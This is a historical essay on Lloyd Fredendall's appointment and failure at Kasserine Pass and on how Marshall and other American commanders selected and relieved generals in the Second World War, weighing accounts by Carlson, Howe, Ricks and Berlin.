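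In the First World War Fredendall served in France, where he worked with a division's signal troops and taught tactics at a corps school. Between the wars he attended Leavenworth, commanded the 57th Infantry in the Philippines for two years and worked for the Chief of Infantry in Washington. He became a major general in September 1940, when the expanding Army was short of senior commanders. By then he was known as a tough trainer of troops.

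Marshall usually wanted younger men, but he made an exception for Fredendall, who was already fifty-six when Marshall became Chief of Staff. According to a magazine profile that Carlson cites, Marshall told a staff meeting, "I like that man: you can see determination all over his face." The wording may be embellished, since the profile appeared in March 1943, but Marshall's letters show the same high opinion. In 1861, people had similarly thought that McClellan looked like a general.

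In November 1941 Fredendall led II Corps in the Carolina manoeuvres, part of the Army's large exercises that year. The corps won a high reputation for "good staff planning", although the phrase apparently comes from its own outline history. The corps also had two setbacks.

In the first exercise, three corps had to cross the Pee Dee River, with Fredendall's in the centre. The corps on his right had a secure foothold on the far bank by the end of the first day. One of Fredendall's two divisions also crossed fairly quickly. The other bombarded an area where there was no enemy, which delayed its own scouts, and then ran into opposing armour. Fredendall's corps ended the day without a firm hold on the far bank.

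In the second exercise, a gap opened between Fredendall's corps and the one beside it. His superiors warned him, but he did nothing. Nearly twenty of George Patton's tanks, with infantry behind them, drove through the gap. Fredendall's side later surrounded this force and, under the rules of the exercise, destroyed it, so the mistake had little consequence for him.

Carlson sees poor judgement in both incidents. His criticism is fair for the gap, because Fredendall had been told about it. The river crossing is weaker evidence, since one division caused most of the delay, and almost any corps commander would show a few errors if his exercises were studied this closely. Fredendall's superiors do not seem to have thought less of him. McNair, who already counted him among the Army's best corps commanders, wrote to Marshall soon afterwards, "I feel strongly that you have something in Fredendall."

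### How he got the command at Oran

In the summer of 1942 Eisenhower was choosing commanders for the invasion of French North Africa, which would land forces near Casablanca, at Algiers and at Oran. Fredendall had lost II Corps in June, when Marshall gave it to Mark Clark because Clark already worked well with the British. Marshall assured Fredendall by letter that the change was no reflection on him. In August Marshall suggested only Fredendall for a landing that planners were considering in the region.

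Eisenhower chose Major General Russell Hartle to command at Oran, expecting him to do "a workmanlike job". Marshall objected on 26 September. He thought Hartle had done all right in Northern Ireland but had given "a decidedly mediocre performance" in cleaning up his unit and providing leadership. Marshall left the decision to Eisenhower but offered to send practically anyone he named, and listed eight generals, including Fredendall. On 1 October Eisenhower asked for Fredendall, whom he had never met.

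Carlson suggests that the recommendation may have been a politely disguised order. The objection to Hartle probably amounted to an order, because a theatre commander was unlikely to keep a man whom the Chief of Staff had described in this way. But Eisenhower was free to choose the replacement. He picked Fredendall largely because Marshall, McNair and Clark all spoke well of him. None of the three had seen Fredendall command in battle, and Clark had recently been McNair's chief of staff, so their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

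Marshall's list is also a small test of how well peacetime records predicted performance in war. Three of the eight men, Fredendall, Ernest Dawley and John Lucas, later lost command of a corps because of how they led it in battle. Two others, William Simpson and Courtney Hodges, rose to command field armies.

### Oran

The landings began on 8 November 1942, and Oran surrendered on the 10th. The defenders were French troops under the Vichy government, which had made peace with Germany in 1940. They fought hard in places. Howe records an armoured counterattack near the airfield at Tafaraoui, and the Americans eventually bypassed the town of St. Cloud. But many of the French did not strongly want to keep the Americans out, and nineteen French soldiers went to prison for sabotaging their own weapons.

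While the fighting was still going on, and before he had the reports, Eisenhower wrote to Marshall that he was confident they would show "brilliant leadership" by Fredendall. The next day he wrote, "I bless the day you urged Fredendall upon me", and called his earlier doubts completely unfounded. He already wanted a third star for Fredendall, and one for Patton too if Casablanca fell promptly.

The three-day fight at Oran, against a half-willing opponent, could show that Fredendall's staff was able to land troops and carry out a prepared plan, but not how he would react when a strong enemy upset the plan. *Tunisia*, the Army's campaign booklet, describes the operations that followed as entirely different in character from the landings. Yet Oran was the only battle on Fredendall's record, and it strongly influenced Eisenhower. The victory may have done more harm than if Fredendall had fought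 no battle, because it replaced Eisenhower's doubts with confidence.

In December Eisenhower rated Fredendall just below Patton among his American commanders, but thought he lacked Patton's imagination in preparing for future tasks. He still chose Fredendall for southern Tunisia because the II Corps staff was closer and had already begun setting up the new headquarters, and because he wanted Patton in Morocco in case Spain entered the war. He regretted that the front would depend so much on tanks, since Fredendall was an infantryman.

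On 25 February, after the defeat, Eisenhower recorded that Patton had been his personal choice for Tunisia. This was convenient for him by then, but his December letters show that he already thought Patton the better general.

### The headquarters near Tébessa

Two mountain chains, the Eastern and Western Dorsals, run roughly north to south through central Tunisia. In January 1943 Allied and Axis forces faced each other along the Eastern Dorsal and fought over its passes. Kasserine Pass is in the Western Dorsal, well behind the Allied line at that time.

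Fredendall put his headquarters in a narrow canyon near Tébessa, nearly seventy miles behind the front, and had two hundred engineers dig shelters into the rock. He did this because German aircraft were hunting for headquarters and he expected to run the corps by telephone and radio. Eisenhower later recalled that this was the only time in the war he saw the staff of a higher headquarters so worried about their own safety.

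On 4 February Eisenhower wrote Fredendall a tactful letter, asking him to watch for subordinates who stayed too close to their command posts. "Generals are expendable just as is any other item in an army," he added. Carlson thinks Eisenhower wrote it after seeing the shelters, but the visit Howe records took place on 13 February, so he may have been acting on what others had told him. Also on 4 February, Eisenhower recommended to Marshall that Fredendall, Patton and the air commander Carl Spaatz become lieutenant generals, and put Fredendall first.

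Several officers went further and called Fredendall a coward. Most of this testimony dates from after the defeat, and much of it came from rivals and critics. Patton, who had quarrelled with him at Fort Benning in 1941 and took over his corps, reported that General Ernest Harmon thought him "a physical and moral coward". Carlson adds a story in which Fredendall and his staff jumped into a ditch under shellfire outside Oran while an amused division commander looked on. But taking cover from artillery is sensible, and Carlson says Germans fired the guns, although the defenders of Oran were French.

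The evidence that Fredendall stayed too far back is better, because Eisenhower was worried about it before the battle. Patton's statement that Fredendall "never went to the front" needs some qualification, since Fredendall visited the 1st Armored Division's command post near Sbeïtla around 10 February, though that was still more than thirty miles from Faïd Pass.

### Orders, Ward and the British

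The best-known example of Fredendall's unclear orders is a telephone call on 19 January. To confuse anyone listening, he told Brigadier General Paul Robinett to move "the walking boys, pop guns, Baker's outfit" and other units to a place beginning with M, and to report to a French gentleman whose name began with J. Robinett complained that the message took him about as long to work out as it would have taken the Germans. But his 3,400 men were on the road soon after dark and had nearly reached their destination by morning, so the call apparently did little damage.

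The next incident did more harm. Robinett led Combat Command B, one of the 1st Armored Division's mixed forces of tanks, infantry and artillery. He was now under French command, and on 22 January he had French orders to attack up the Ousseltia valley. Fredendall told him to stop and defend instead. While a staff officer tried to sort out the contradiction, an accurate air strike hit the Germans, and Robinett lost the chance to follow it with an attack. Fredendall had given orders to a force that was still under French command, although he had left a conference with Eisenhower expecting to take over that part of the front.

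Fredendall also fell out with Major General Orlando Ward, who commanded the 1st Armored Division. Kim (2017) argues in *The United States 1st Armored Division and Mission Command* that Fredendall and the division had not established mutual trust before the fighting at Faïd Pass at the end of January. In Kim's view, this lack of trust kept them from forming a common picture of the situation and kept Ward's officers from acting on their own initiative.

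The events of those two weeks support much of this argument. Fredendall planned to attack the town of Maknassy, but decided to raid Sened, which was on the way, first. Ward objected that the raid would give the plan away. His troops took ninety-six prisoners and had only two men wounded, but the raid also drew German and Italian reinforcements. When Ward's troops returned a week later for the main attack, they met much stronger resistance.

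On 30 January German armour attacked about 1,000 French soldiers at Faïd Pass. The French asked for help early and repeatedly. Fredendall's headquarters ordered part of Ward's division to counterattack without seriously weakening the defence of Sbeïtla. The first American troops arrived too late to save the position. Another force under Colonel Robert Stack was approaching the battle on 31 January when new orders sent it south towards Maknassy. II Corps wrongly believed that the counterattack at Faïd was making progress.

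The next day Fredendall told one of Ward's colonels, who was also attacking towards Maknassy, "Use your tanks and shove." Fredendall put another general in charge of that attack, but Ward did not know this and sent the colonel different instructions. By 3 February the Allies had lost Faïd Pass and given up the attack on Maknassy.

Fredendall also openly disliked the British, particularly General Kenneth Anderson, who commanded the British First Army and, from late January, II Corps as well. Eisenhower raised the matter in his letter of 4 February and said he was no longer worried about it. Other American generals, including Patton, shared the prejudice, but Fredendall had to take orders from Anderson in the middle of a campaign.

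On 11 February Fredendall sent Ward a written plan for defending the area west of Faïd Pass. He assigned an infantry battalion to one hill, Djebel Ksaïra, and most of another battalion, with an artillery battery and a tank company, to a second, Djebel Lessouda. A mobile reserve would wait between them, near the village of Sidi Bou Zid. He added by hand that he wanted "a very strong active defense". A corps commander would normally let his division commander, who was much closer to the area, decide where to place battalions.

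### Sidi Bou Zid and Kasserine Pass

The Germans came through Faïd Pass at about 6:30 a.m. on 14 February. Their two armoured divisions had more than 200 medium tanks and about a dozen heavy Tigers. One division passed around Djebel Lessouda, and the other approached Sidi Bou Zid from the south. The American reserve of about forty tanks went to meet them, but the German guns had a longer range. By afternoon the Americans were retreating across the plain, leaving their infantry stranded on the hills.

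The American force at Sidi Bou Zid lost 44 tanks that day, according to *The Enemy Strikes at U.S. II Corps*, Howe's chapter on the battle. The force reported 6 men killed, 22 wounded and 134 missing, figures that cannot include all the infantry cut off on the hills.

Fredendall, who was near Tébessa, received only sketchy reports. His distance from the battle can't have helped, but even Ward, who was much closer, did not think the situation was grave until nearly noon. The Allies still underestimated the enemy that evening. They thought one of the two German divisions was farther north, so Anderson released only one battalion of Combat Command B's tanks.

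On 15 February Stack led a counterattack across about thirteen miles of open plain. He expected to meet 55 or 60 tanks. The Germans let his column come within range, then struck it from both flanks, and by late afternoon it was withdrawing in a hurry.

The Allies then gave up Sbeïtla and fell back to the Western Dorsal. The Germans attacked Kasserine Pass on 19 February and took it the next day. Farther north, the Allies held the gap at Sbiba, as Howe describes in *The Enemy Is Turned Back*.

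Carlson puts American casualties at 6,000 out of roughly 30,000 men, and German losses at under 1,000. Totals for Kasserine depend partly on which dates are used for the battle. Carlson begins it on the evening of 19 February, while Kim dates it from 14 to 25 February. The 6,000 figure probably covers the longer period, including the troops cut off at Sidi Bou Zid. By 10 February, after more than a month in Tunisia, II Corps had reported only 699 casualties.

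### The handover to Harmon

On 20 February Eisenhower sent Harmon to help Fredendall and, if necessary, to intervene in the battle. When Harmon reached the headquarters on the 23rd, Fredendall asked him whether it should move back. Harmon said no. Fredendall agreed to stay, turned the battle over to Harmon, and slept for most of a day. The historian Victor Davis Hanson has suggested that Fredendall may have been drunk. Exhaustion after nine days of retreat would explain the sleep just as well.

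Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, the German commander in the Mediterranean, approved Erwin Rommel's decision to break off the attack on 22 February, according to Howe's chapter *The Enemy Strives to Retain the Initiative*. The German advance was over when Harmon arrived, so the dates don't support Patton's diary claim that Harmon won the battle and drove the Germans out of the pass. Harmon may have steadied the headquarters. By the same reasoning, Fredendall's collapse did not lose the battle, but it did show Eisenhower that his corps commander had stopped commanding.

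Eisenhower still hesitated. On 22 February he assured Fredendall of his confidence, and on 2 March he was still sending him advice about choosing subordinates. A day later he told Marshall that Fredendall had difficulty in picking good men and, even worse, "in getting the best out of subordinates". Harmon, Anderson, Lucian Truscott and Eisenhower's own chief of staff all urged him to act. General Harold Alexander, the British officer who had just taken over the ground forces in Tunisia, visited Fredendall and told Eisenhower, "I'm sure you must have better men than that." By 6 March Patton had replaced Fredendall as corps commander.

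Fredendall went home to a hero's welcome and took command of the Second Army, which trained troops in Tennessee. A few months later he became a lieutenant general. Eisenhower had recommended using his experience in training, and Fredendall seems to have done this work well. McNair praised his "force and decisiveness" in 1944, but also reprimanded him for insulting an officer in front of the man's subordinates. Like McClellan, Fredendall had a talent for preparing troops, and he kept it after failing in battle.

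### Other causes of the defeat

Several other causes could have produced the defeat at Kasserine, so Carlson's conclusion that Fredendall must bear most of the blame is too simple. The table lists the main decisions behind the losses at Sidi Bou Zid, mostly from Howe's account.

| Decision | Who made or accepted it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hold forward positions along the Eastern Dorsal | Eisenhower, then Anderson and Fredendall on 5 February | American troops stood on an open plain facing passes that the enemy held |
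| Keep Combat Command B near Maktar | Anderson | 110 of the 1st Armored Division's 202 medium tanks missed the first day |
| Place infantry on two separate hills | Fredendall | German armour went around the hills and cut the infantry off |
| Leave the positions unchanged on 13 February | Eisenhower, after meeting Anderson and Fredendall | The attack came the next morning |
| Counterattack on 15 February | Ward, with one battalion released by Anderson | A small force met a much larger one |

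Eisenhower had repeatedly told Anderson to keep the 1st Armored Division concentrated. With all its tanks together, it could have been a formidable opponent for the Germans at Sidi Bou Zid. Anderson kept the largest part of it farther north because he expected an attack there. Fredendall's own intelligence officer also expected the main attack elsewhere, at Gafsa. But II Corps shared responsibility for scattering the division. When Eisenhower wanted it concentrated in January, II Corps delayed so that all its units could get some combat experience. Fredendall's first plan for that month called for four simultaneous attacks, some about a hundred miles apart.

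Howe reports in *The Enemy Drives Back the Allied Southern Flank* that on 15 February Anderson himself decided that holding the forward positions had been too ambitious. Eisenhower had seen part of the ground the night before the attack and thought the troops were positioned as well as the circumstances allowed. He had never commanded in battle before November 1942 either, and Carlson thinks he interfered too closely with his subordinates.

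The chain of command would have been difficult for any commander. In early January the British, French and Americans in Tunisia each had their own commander, and all three reported to Eisenhower. On 21 January he asked Anderson to coordinate them. Three days later he put II Corps under Anderson, who had a front of about 200 miles and poor communications. American units sometimes received conflicting orders from Anderson and Fredendall.

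The Americans also had weaker weapons. The 37-millimetre antitank gun, which the umpires had credited with stopping tanks in 1941, did little against German armour. Fredendall knew this and had complained about it crudely. American tanks had thinner armour and shorter-range guns than German tanks. Mud and supply problems hampered the American air squadrons, and the Allies reorganised their air command during the battle. At Sidi Bou Zid, German dive-bombers repeatedly hit a battalion of heavy howitzers as it tried to move, and destroyed it as a fighting unit.

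Patton's results after he replaced Fredendall are imperfect evidence of how much difference a better general would have made at Kasserine. On 23 March, less than three weeks after he took over, the 1st Infantry Division held off German armour near El Guettar. But by then the Allies had reorganised their ground and air forces, and the troops had another month's experience. Patton also had the advantage of attacking at a time his superiors had chosen.

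Another commander in Fredendall's place would probably also have lost ground at Faïd and Sidi Bou Zid, but he might have lost less ground and fewer men if he had listened to Ward and let him position his own battalions.

### What his superiors could have known

The gap in the Carolinas is the clearest warning in Fredendall's peacetime record. He had been told of a danger and carried on with his own plan. He acted similarly during his attack on Maknassy. He knew the Germans were preparing an offensive, but when it came at Faïd, he kept troops on the Maknassy attack. These two incidents suggest a habit but are too few to establish one.

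Fredendall's severity with subordinates was a warning sign that his superiors mistook for a strength. In 1941 McNair admired his readiness to replace weak officers. This raises standards in a training camp, because there is time to find replacements and no combat. In Tunisia Fredendall had to work with the commanders he had, and the same severity probably contributed to the distrust between him and Ward. Truscott described him as critical of both superiors and subordinates, and inclined to jump to conclusions.

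His conduct after Oran also offered some evidence. He settled into the city's Grand Hotel but headed his dispatches "II Corps – In the field". He paid little attention to his political adviser and left Axis sympathisers in local office. This showed how he behaved once nobody was pressing him, though it did not prove that he would fail in battle.

The exercises could have tested where Fredendall put his headquarters and how often he left it, but Carlson's account of the Carolinas mentions neither. They could not test whether he would think clearly when enemy aircraft might kill him. They also lasted only days, whereas he had been in Tunisia for six weeks when the main attack came. They never required him to obey a foreign general he disliked while his troops were losing.

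Marshall still thought highly of Fredendall a year after Kasserine. In March 1944 he suggested Simpson and Fredendall to Eisenhower as possible commanders of a field army in Normandy. Eisenhower replied that he much preferred Simpson.

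## Marshall's removals of American commanders, 1940 to 1945

Marshall's lasting faith in Fredendall seems inconsistent with his reputation for removing weak officers quickly and without sentiment. Popular accounts of one long purge combine three different processes. In 1941 a board in Washington read the files of regular officers and took some of them off the active list. That autumn Marshall and McNair watched generals command on manoeuvres. Once the Army was fighting, senior commanders relieved generals who did badly in battle, and only these reliefs are evidence of how men with good peacetime records fought.

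### The board under Malin Craig

In 1940 the Army had about 14,000 regular officers and almost no way to remove one for being mediocre. Watson (1950), in *Officer Selection, Promotion, and Rejection*, a chapter of the Army's official history, explains that under the old procedure a superior could propose an officer for "Class B", meaning unfit for active duty, but five boards, the Secretary of War and the President were all involved before he left. This took six months to a year and a half, and Marshall told Congress that outside pressure could then delay final approval by another six months. Between 1936 and 1940 the Army provisionally put 61 regular officers in Class B, then restored 24 to duty and removed 37.

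In August 1940 the Army's personnel staff proposed replacing the existing removal procedure with one board of generals, which could recommend removing an officer for any reason it thought sufficient. The proposal became law on 29 July 1941. Malin Craig, Marshall's predecessor as Chief of Staff, returned to active duty to head the board. The Army first called it the Removal Board, and later, when it had other duties as well, the Appointment Board.

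Marshall initialled instructions telling the board not to let a long and successful career offset a failure in 1940 or 1941. They ended, "The measure must be today's performance." This helped when friends of the officers chosen for removal, some of them in Congress, wrote to protest that these were veterans with excellent records, because Marshall's staff could reply that nobody disputed the records.

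But in 1941 the Army was not yet fighting, so "today's performance" meant training recruits and running camps. Craig's board still judged officers on their peacetime records, but on more recent ones.

Published figures for the purge range from about 140 officers to more than 600, mostly because they count different people. Time's *Housecleaning* (September 1941) gives an early total for Craig's board. The highest figure is Marshall's own estimate, which appears in HistoryNet's extract from *The Generals* (2012), by the journalist Thomas Ricks.

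| Figure | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 per cent | Regular officers whom Marshall told Congress he expected to lose, or roughly 140 | Watson |
| 170 | Regular officers whom the board had recommended for removal by September 1941 (66 of them applied to retire) | Time |
| 195 | Regular officers who left the active list from June to November 1941, or 1.3 per cent | Watson |
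| 269 | National Guard and Reserve officers who left in the same months | Watson |
| At least 600 | All officers whom Marshall thought he had forced out before the United States entered the war | HistoryNet |

The figures of 170 and 195 are consistent, since the first is a running total and the second is the final one. Watson's count begins in June 1941, before the law passed, so a few of the 195 may have left under the old rules. Adding the Guard and Reserve officers gives 464. Marshall's estimate is about 136 higher. He may have included men who left before June 1941, or he may have remembered the number as larger than it was.

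The 195 officers were 31 colonels, 117 lieutenant colonels, 31 majors and 16 captains. Since none were generals, the board's work is not evidence about generals, although books on Marshall often mention it alongside his dismissal of generals. No one can say how the 195 would have done in battle, because the Army never sent them into one.

The board does show that Marshall thought an officer's record up to 1939 was a poor guide to his usefulness in a large modern army, mainly because the officer had since grown old. He based this on the First World War, in which he had seen 27 American divisions in battle. He told Congress that physical exhaustion had led to more reliefs of field officers (majors to colonels) there than any other cause. He had also watched General John Pershing, the American commander in France, deal with officers who disappointed him. According to HistoryNet, Pershing relieved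 at least six division commanders and two corps commanders, and the Army removed some 1,400 lower-ranking officers from combat posts. Many of them had to appear before boards in Blois, and Carlson notes that men at the front lived in fear of being "blooeyed".

When a regimental commander asked in early 1941 for a quick way to drop unsuitable reservists, Marshall's personnel staff answered that every officer should have at least three months to prove himself, and that it did not want a second Blois. Politics also protected some officers. One brigadier general was often away serving in his state legislature and neglected his division's training. His division commander, a reclassification board, the army commander and the personnel staff all wanted him removed. An advisory board of former Guard and Reserve officers disagreed, and Marshall and the Secretary of War found him another job.

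Marshall also still used written records in promotions. In December 1940 the personnel staff suggested that the board choosing new brigadier generals consider colonels and lieutenant colonels rated "superior". Another board examined 2,521 lieutenant colonels for promotion and accepted 800. It passed over 56 men rated "superior" for ten straight years, and the personnel staff formally protested. The ratings no longer distinguished officers very well. When a senator asked about a friend who had missed promotion, Marshall pointed out that the man had several "excellent" ratings, but that nearly 65 per cent of the officers in his branch were on the "superior" list.

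Age limits removed more officers from fighting units than Craig's board did, usually without ending their careers. By the spring of 1942, more than 15,000 over-age officers filled 83 per cent of the jobs in the corps areas, the Army's regional commands at home.

### The manoeuvres as a test

Generals were not tested until the manoeuvres. Marshall told the journalist George Fielding Eliot that he would put his new commanders through "the severest tests which I can devise in time of peace". He meant to move them without warning into harder and harder jobs, and to drop anyone who faltered. Carlson quotes McNair as saying before the 1941 exercises, "We've got some bum Generals, and maybe I'm one of them." McNair promised to weed them out.

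American generals had very little practice commanding corps and armies. Marshall's *Biennial Reports* describe the exercises of spring 1940, with about 70,000 troops, as the first genuine corps and army manoeuvres in the country's history. In September 1941 nearly half a million men were in the field, and two armies fought mock battles in Louisiana, first along the Red River and then around Shreveport. The Army held two more exercises in the Carolinas that November. Umpires decided the outcome of the fighting by counting weapons.

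According to Ricks, 42 generals commanded a division, a corps or an army in the manoeuvres, and only 11 of them went on to command in combat. Defense Media Network seems to use the same count, but it describes the other 31 as corps and division commanders whom the Army relieved outright or moved to career-ending jobs. That is a much stronger claim, because a general who had not failed in Louisiana could still miss combat if he had reached an age limit or the Army wanted him to train troops at home.

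Age alone accounts for some of the 31, who would have lost their divisions however well they performed on manoeuvres. In September 1941 the War Department set maximum ages for combat officers up to major general. Reporters worked out that the limits would remove the commanders of at least three, and possibly six, of the 18 National Guard divisions, and none of the commanders of the Regular Army's 17.

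It is also unclear how much the exercises influenced Marshall's choices. Time reported that the Army had told all officers in field units that their performance that autumn would decide whether they stayed. According to another HistoryNet article, very few senior National Guard officers passed, and Marshall mercilessly weeded out the rest. Eisenhower, who took part, later recalled that Marshall "just took them and threw them out of the room".

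Christopher Gabel, who wrote the Army's official study of the exercises, *The U.S. Army GHQ Maneuvers of 1941* (1991), is more sceptical. In the preface he writes that prominent soldiers and writers had credited the manoeuvres with shaping the wartime Army, but that he could find no detailed account to support this. According to Carlson, Gabel thinks the exercises mostly prepared men whom Marshall had already chosen.

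A Marshall Foundation article (2014) describes how Marshall came to know many of the future senior commanders in earlier posts, above all during his five years at the Infantry School at Fort Benning. *U.S. Army World War II Corps Commanders* (Berlin, 1989) covers the 34 men who led a corps in combat during the war and names seven who had taught or studied with Marshall at Benning. Most of the 34 were still colonels in December 1941. Berlin lists only three, Oscar Griswold, George Patton and Innis Swift, as having commanded a division before the war. By his own account, Alvan Gillem also had an armoured division by the time of Pearl Harbor, and Fredendall already had a corps. Most of the others did not yet have a division, so Marshall could not have seen in the manoeuvres how they handled one.

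Eisenhower and Gabel can both be right. The exercises may have helped decide which of the older generals left, while their replacements rose because of what Marshall knew about them before the exercises.

It is almost impossible to judge how well the manoeuvres predicted performance in war. McNair thought highly of Fredendall, who failed, but most of his other judgements were never tested, because about three-quarters of the generals he had watched did not command in combat.

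### How often commanders lost their posts in battle

Ricks counts 155 officers who commanded American divisions in combat during the war. In CNAS's *General Failure* (2012), an article based on his book, he finds that their superiors relieved 16 of them for cause, or about one in ten. Rawson puts the number of division commanders at 140, which would raise the rate to 11 per cent. Both rates are averages across very different campaigns. Rawson found five removals in seven weeks in Normandy, which would be almost a third of Ricks's total if the two men define relief in the same way.

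For the corps, Berlin gives names and reasons. Seven of his 34 commanders lost their posts, two of them purely because of illness.

| Commander | Relieved | Age | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd Fredendall | March 1943, Tunisia | 59 | Badly placed troops and weak leadership at Kasserine |
| Ernest Dawley | September 1943, Salerno | 57 | Confusion in the beachhead, fatigue, and a poor impression on visiting generals |
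| John Lucas | February 1944, Anzio | 54 | Worn out, and too cautious in Mark Clark's opinion |
| Gilbert Cook | August 1944, France | 54 | Circulatory disease, at his own request |
| Charles Corlett | October 1944, Aachen | 55 | Poor health, and slow progress against German fortifications |
| John Millikin | March 1945, Remagen | 57 | His handling of the bridge over the Rhine and the bridgehead |
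| Manton Eddy | April 1945 | 52 | High blood pressure |

This leaves five reliefs in which performance played a part, or 15 per cent of the group. Ricks also counts at least five. The historian Stephen Taaffe surveyed more than three dozen of the most senior field commanders in *Marshall and His Generals* (2011), according to StrategyPage's *Book Review*. He also concluded that just five lost their posts because of failure on the battlefield, according to The Washington Times (2012). This agreement makes the number more credible, but what the number means is less certain. Clark relieved Lucas "without prejudice", meaning the relief was not supposed to count against him, and Corlett really was ill.

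Berlin's table also allows a rough check on peacetime records, and it suggests that class rank at Leavenworth was a poor guide to wartime command. Fredendall and Millikin, who were both relieved, had finished in the top fifth of their classes, at 30th of 151 and 30th of 245. Griswold finished 189th of 258 and Swift 123rd of 151, and both led corps against the Japanese without being relieved. Service in the First World War was no better a guide. Lucas, who was also relieved, had fought and been wounded in it, while Omar Bradley had spent it training troops in Washington state.

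Age is a somewhat better predictor. Four of the five men who lost a corps at least partly because of performance were among the older 17 of the 34, and only Lucas was among the younger 17. Marshall would have expected this. But the pattern rests on five cases, and the generals who decided on reliefs may have shared his opinion of older men and been quicker to give up on them. Swift, the oldest of the group, was sixty-two when he took over I Corps in the Pacific, and he led it for nearly a year and a half.

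Superiors with recent experience of the war also found it hard to predict how commanders would perform. In June 1944 Patton ranked Cook first among the ten corps commanders he knew who had not yet been in battle. Cook led his corps in the drive to the Seine that August, then had to give up command because he could hardly move about. Patton had also thought highly of Millikin.

Like Rawson's count, these rates leave out commanders whom the Army replaced before their units reached combat. They also leave out officers outside the divisions and corps. When General George Kenney took over the Army's air operations in the southwest Pacific in 1942, he removed five generals he considered deadwood, along with 40 colonels and lieutenant colonels.

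### The 90th Division in Normandy

Ricks's main example is the 90th Infantry Division, which went into action a few days after the Normandy landings under Brigadier General Jay MacKelvie. On 12 June 1944 MacKelvie's deputy, Brigadier General Sam Williams, went looking for him and found him sheltering in a drainage ditch beside a hedgerow. Williams shouted at him to get out and walk to his vehicle where the men could see him. The next day the corps commander, J. Lawton Collins, came on foot to see the division. He could find no regimental or battalion headquarters, saw no fighting and heard no shelling. He relieved MacKelvie that day.

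The new commander, Major General Eugene Landrum, dismissed two of the division's three regimental commanders on Collins's instructions. One of them had held his post for less than a month. Landrum also fell out with Williams and asked for a more optimistic and calming deputy. Bradley, then the senior American general in France, agreed and reduced Williams to colonel. A few weeks later Bradley relieved Landrum as well.

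Bradley had brought Brigadier General Raymond McLain from Italy to England and kept him there to replace the next commander he had to dismiss. Within two days of taking over, McLain gave Bradley a list of 16 officers, all majors or above, whom he wanted out of the division.

One company of the 90th Division began a day in July with 142 men and ended it with 32, and in six weeks the division requested more replacements than it had infantrymen at the start. Later that summer, one of its battalions, with 265 men, surrendered to a German patrol of 50 men and two tanks. Yet the division recovered. First Army's staff had wanted to break it up, but Bradley later called it one of the most outstanding divisions in Europe. Henry Gole, a retired colonel who studied the division, credits the quick removal of commanders.

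Gole is probably right about part of this. MacKelvie would not leave a ditch, so he could not command 15,000 men, and nothing suggests that he would have improved with time. But replacing him did not fix the division, since Bradley thought Landrum failed too. Gole also attributes the improvement to junior officers who proved good at fighting and rose to command battalions. Some of them would have risen under any general, because so many of their seniors were dead or wounded. The survivors had also learned a great deal by August. To separate McLain's effect from these other causes, one would need a similar division that kept its first commander.

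Williams's removal counts against the view that the right commanders were relieved. He had tried to get MacKelvie out of the ditch, yet he lost his post and his general's star because he did not get on with a man whom Bradley dismissed soon afterwards.

McLain was an Oklahoma National Guardsman who had left school after the sixth grade. In Berlin's group of 34, he is the only Guardsman and the only one without some higher education, and his Leavenworth course lasted three months instead of a year or two. On paper he was the weakest candidate. But he had battle experience by the time Bradley chose him, and after a few months with the 90th he took over Corlett's corps. His career shows that selecting commanders on schooling alone can miss a good one, though a single case cannot show that peacetime records are useless.

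### The argument over quick relief

Ricks concludes from cases like the 90th that the Army of the Second World War expected some generals to fail, gave them a few months, and replaced those who did not succeed. In his view, capable officers rose quickly and bad commanders were removed before they did too much damage. He also thinks the policy gave other generals good reason to take sensible risks, since they could be promoted for succeeding and dismissed for failing. Ricks contrasts this with Vietnam, where generals almost never dismissed other generals. In Iraq and Afghanistan, he could find no general whom the military had relieved for ineffectiveness in combat, and he regards this as an important reason why those two wars went badly.

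Some removed commanders got second chances, and Ricks counts this in the system's favour. At least five generals who lost a combat command later led another division in battle. One was Orlando Ward, whose quarrels with Fredendall had done much harm in Tunisia. Landrum and Williams also got second chances, as did one of the regimental commanders Landrum had dismissed.

These second chances both support and weaken Ricks's argument. The Army gave five of the sixteen relieved division commanders another division, so it evidently did not regard relief as a reliable judgment of a man's ability. Ricks admits that the reliefs were imprecise and that some were clearly mistakes, but he defends their cumulative effect.

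Some generals at the time thought that commanders were relieved too quickly. The Washington Times reports that Patton believed in sometimes being patient with generals whose units were in action for the first time. Bradley was less lenient, and wrote that many division commanders had failed only because they would not be tough enough on their subordinates. But he had second thoughts about Millikin, whom General Courtney Hodges had relieved at Remagen with an unsatisfactory rating. Millikin formally objected that his decisions had been justified in the circumstances. Bradley noted on the report that Millikin had had limited experience and that his successor was better qualified, but added that the relief should not harm Millikin's record. Millikin was commanding a division within a month of losing his corps.

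The Civil War gives some support to the case for patience. After Shiloh, a strict rule of quick relief would have removed Grant.

Carlson objects that the personal connections that had helped generals get their posts also protected the most senior ones when they did badly. The problem looks worse in Berlin's list of reliefs than in Carlson's own summary. Clark relieved Dawley and Lucas. Hodges relieved Millikin and was the dissatisfied army commander in Corlett's case. Four of the five corps commanders who lost their posts because of their performance were therefore serving under Clark or Hodges. Carlson considers both men failures who kept their armies. If he is right, some of the corps commanders may have lost their posts because of their superiors' mistakes.

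Armed Forces Journal's *Command and accountability* (2012), a largely admiring review of Ricks's book, makes a similar complaint. Clark was known for relieving senior officers who made him look bad. The reviewer thinks Clark's own performance was already below standard at Salerno, yet nobody relieved him. Douglas MacArthur also stayed in place, which the reviewer thinks makes a mockery of any claim that the Army applied relief consistently. Rivalry between the services mattered too. On Saipan in 1944, the Marine general Holland Smith relieved an Army division commander, Ralph Smith. Ricks and the reviewer both think the Marine was right, but the Army sided with its own general.

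The consequences of being relieved were just as uneven. Fredendall received a third star after losing his corps, while Dawley went back to his permanent rank of colonel. Berlin explains that Fredendall's promotion was already under way and that Marshall and Eisenhower still thought he could be useful. That may be true, but both had praised Fredendall warmly in writing, and demoting him would have meant admitting how wrong they had been.

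It is harder to prove that patronage caused bad appointments. Berlin finds that 21 of his 34 corps commanders had a personal connection with Marshall, McNair or Eisenhower, but successful commanders such as Collins and Matthew Ridgway had one too. Carlson has stronger evidence that patronage affected who kept a command. Among generals who made similar mistakes at different levels, those closest to Eisenhower and Marshall kept theirs. Rank may partly explain this, because the generals closest to Eisenhower tended to be more senior, and an army commander is harder to replace in the middle of a campaign than a corps commander.

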